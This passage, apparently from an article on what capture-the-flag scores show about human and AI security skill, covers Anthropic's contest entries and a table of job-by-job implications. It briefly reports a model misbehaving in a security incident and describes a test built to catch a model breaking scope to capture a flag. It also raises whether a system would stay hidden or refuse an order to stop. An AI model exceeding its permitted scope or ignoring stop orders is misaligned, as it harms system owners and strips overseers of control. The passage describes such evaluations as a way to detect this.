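Anthropic has entered its Claude models in live competitions, including picoCTF, AI vs. Humans and a collegiate contest in which teams defend a network against human attackers. Live events use new puzzles, so memorised answers are less of a problem, and the defence contest covers work that Jeopardy-style puzzles omit.

Anthropic has also used a capture-the-flag task to test something that has little to do with skill. After one of its models misbehaved in a security incident that earlier checks had not predicted, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. A model that captures the flag must have broken the rules, so the right response is presumably to stop and say that the task is impossible. Employers could give candidates the same kind of task, since ordinary contests don't test whether someone knows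 when to stop.

Governments also need better tests. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in July 2026 that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do.

### What a high score supports in each job

The table assumes a high score on hard puzzles with no published solutions. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence about people and AI systems. "System" means a model together with its scaffold.

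| Job | What a high human score supports | What a high AI score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | The person can probably break into systems. An employer still needs to check reporting, thoroughness and respect for scope. | The system can exploit many kinds of flaw. A buyer still needs to try it on a whole network, count its false findings and check that it stays in scope. |
| Red teamer | The person has part of the technical skill. Stealth, planning and deceiving staff remain untested. | The system may manage individual steps of an attack. Success on a range adds evidence that it can combine them, but not that it can do so while defenders are watching. |
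| Vulnerability researcher | The person is well worth interviewing and trying out on real software. Published flaws are better evidence. | The system is worth trying on current software with no planted flaws. Zero-days it has already found are better evidence. |
| State operator | The person could probably learn the technical work. The score is little guide to patience, discretion or obeying an order to stop. | The system may be able to get into a network. The score is no guide to whether it can stay hidden for weeks or will stop when told. |
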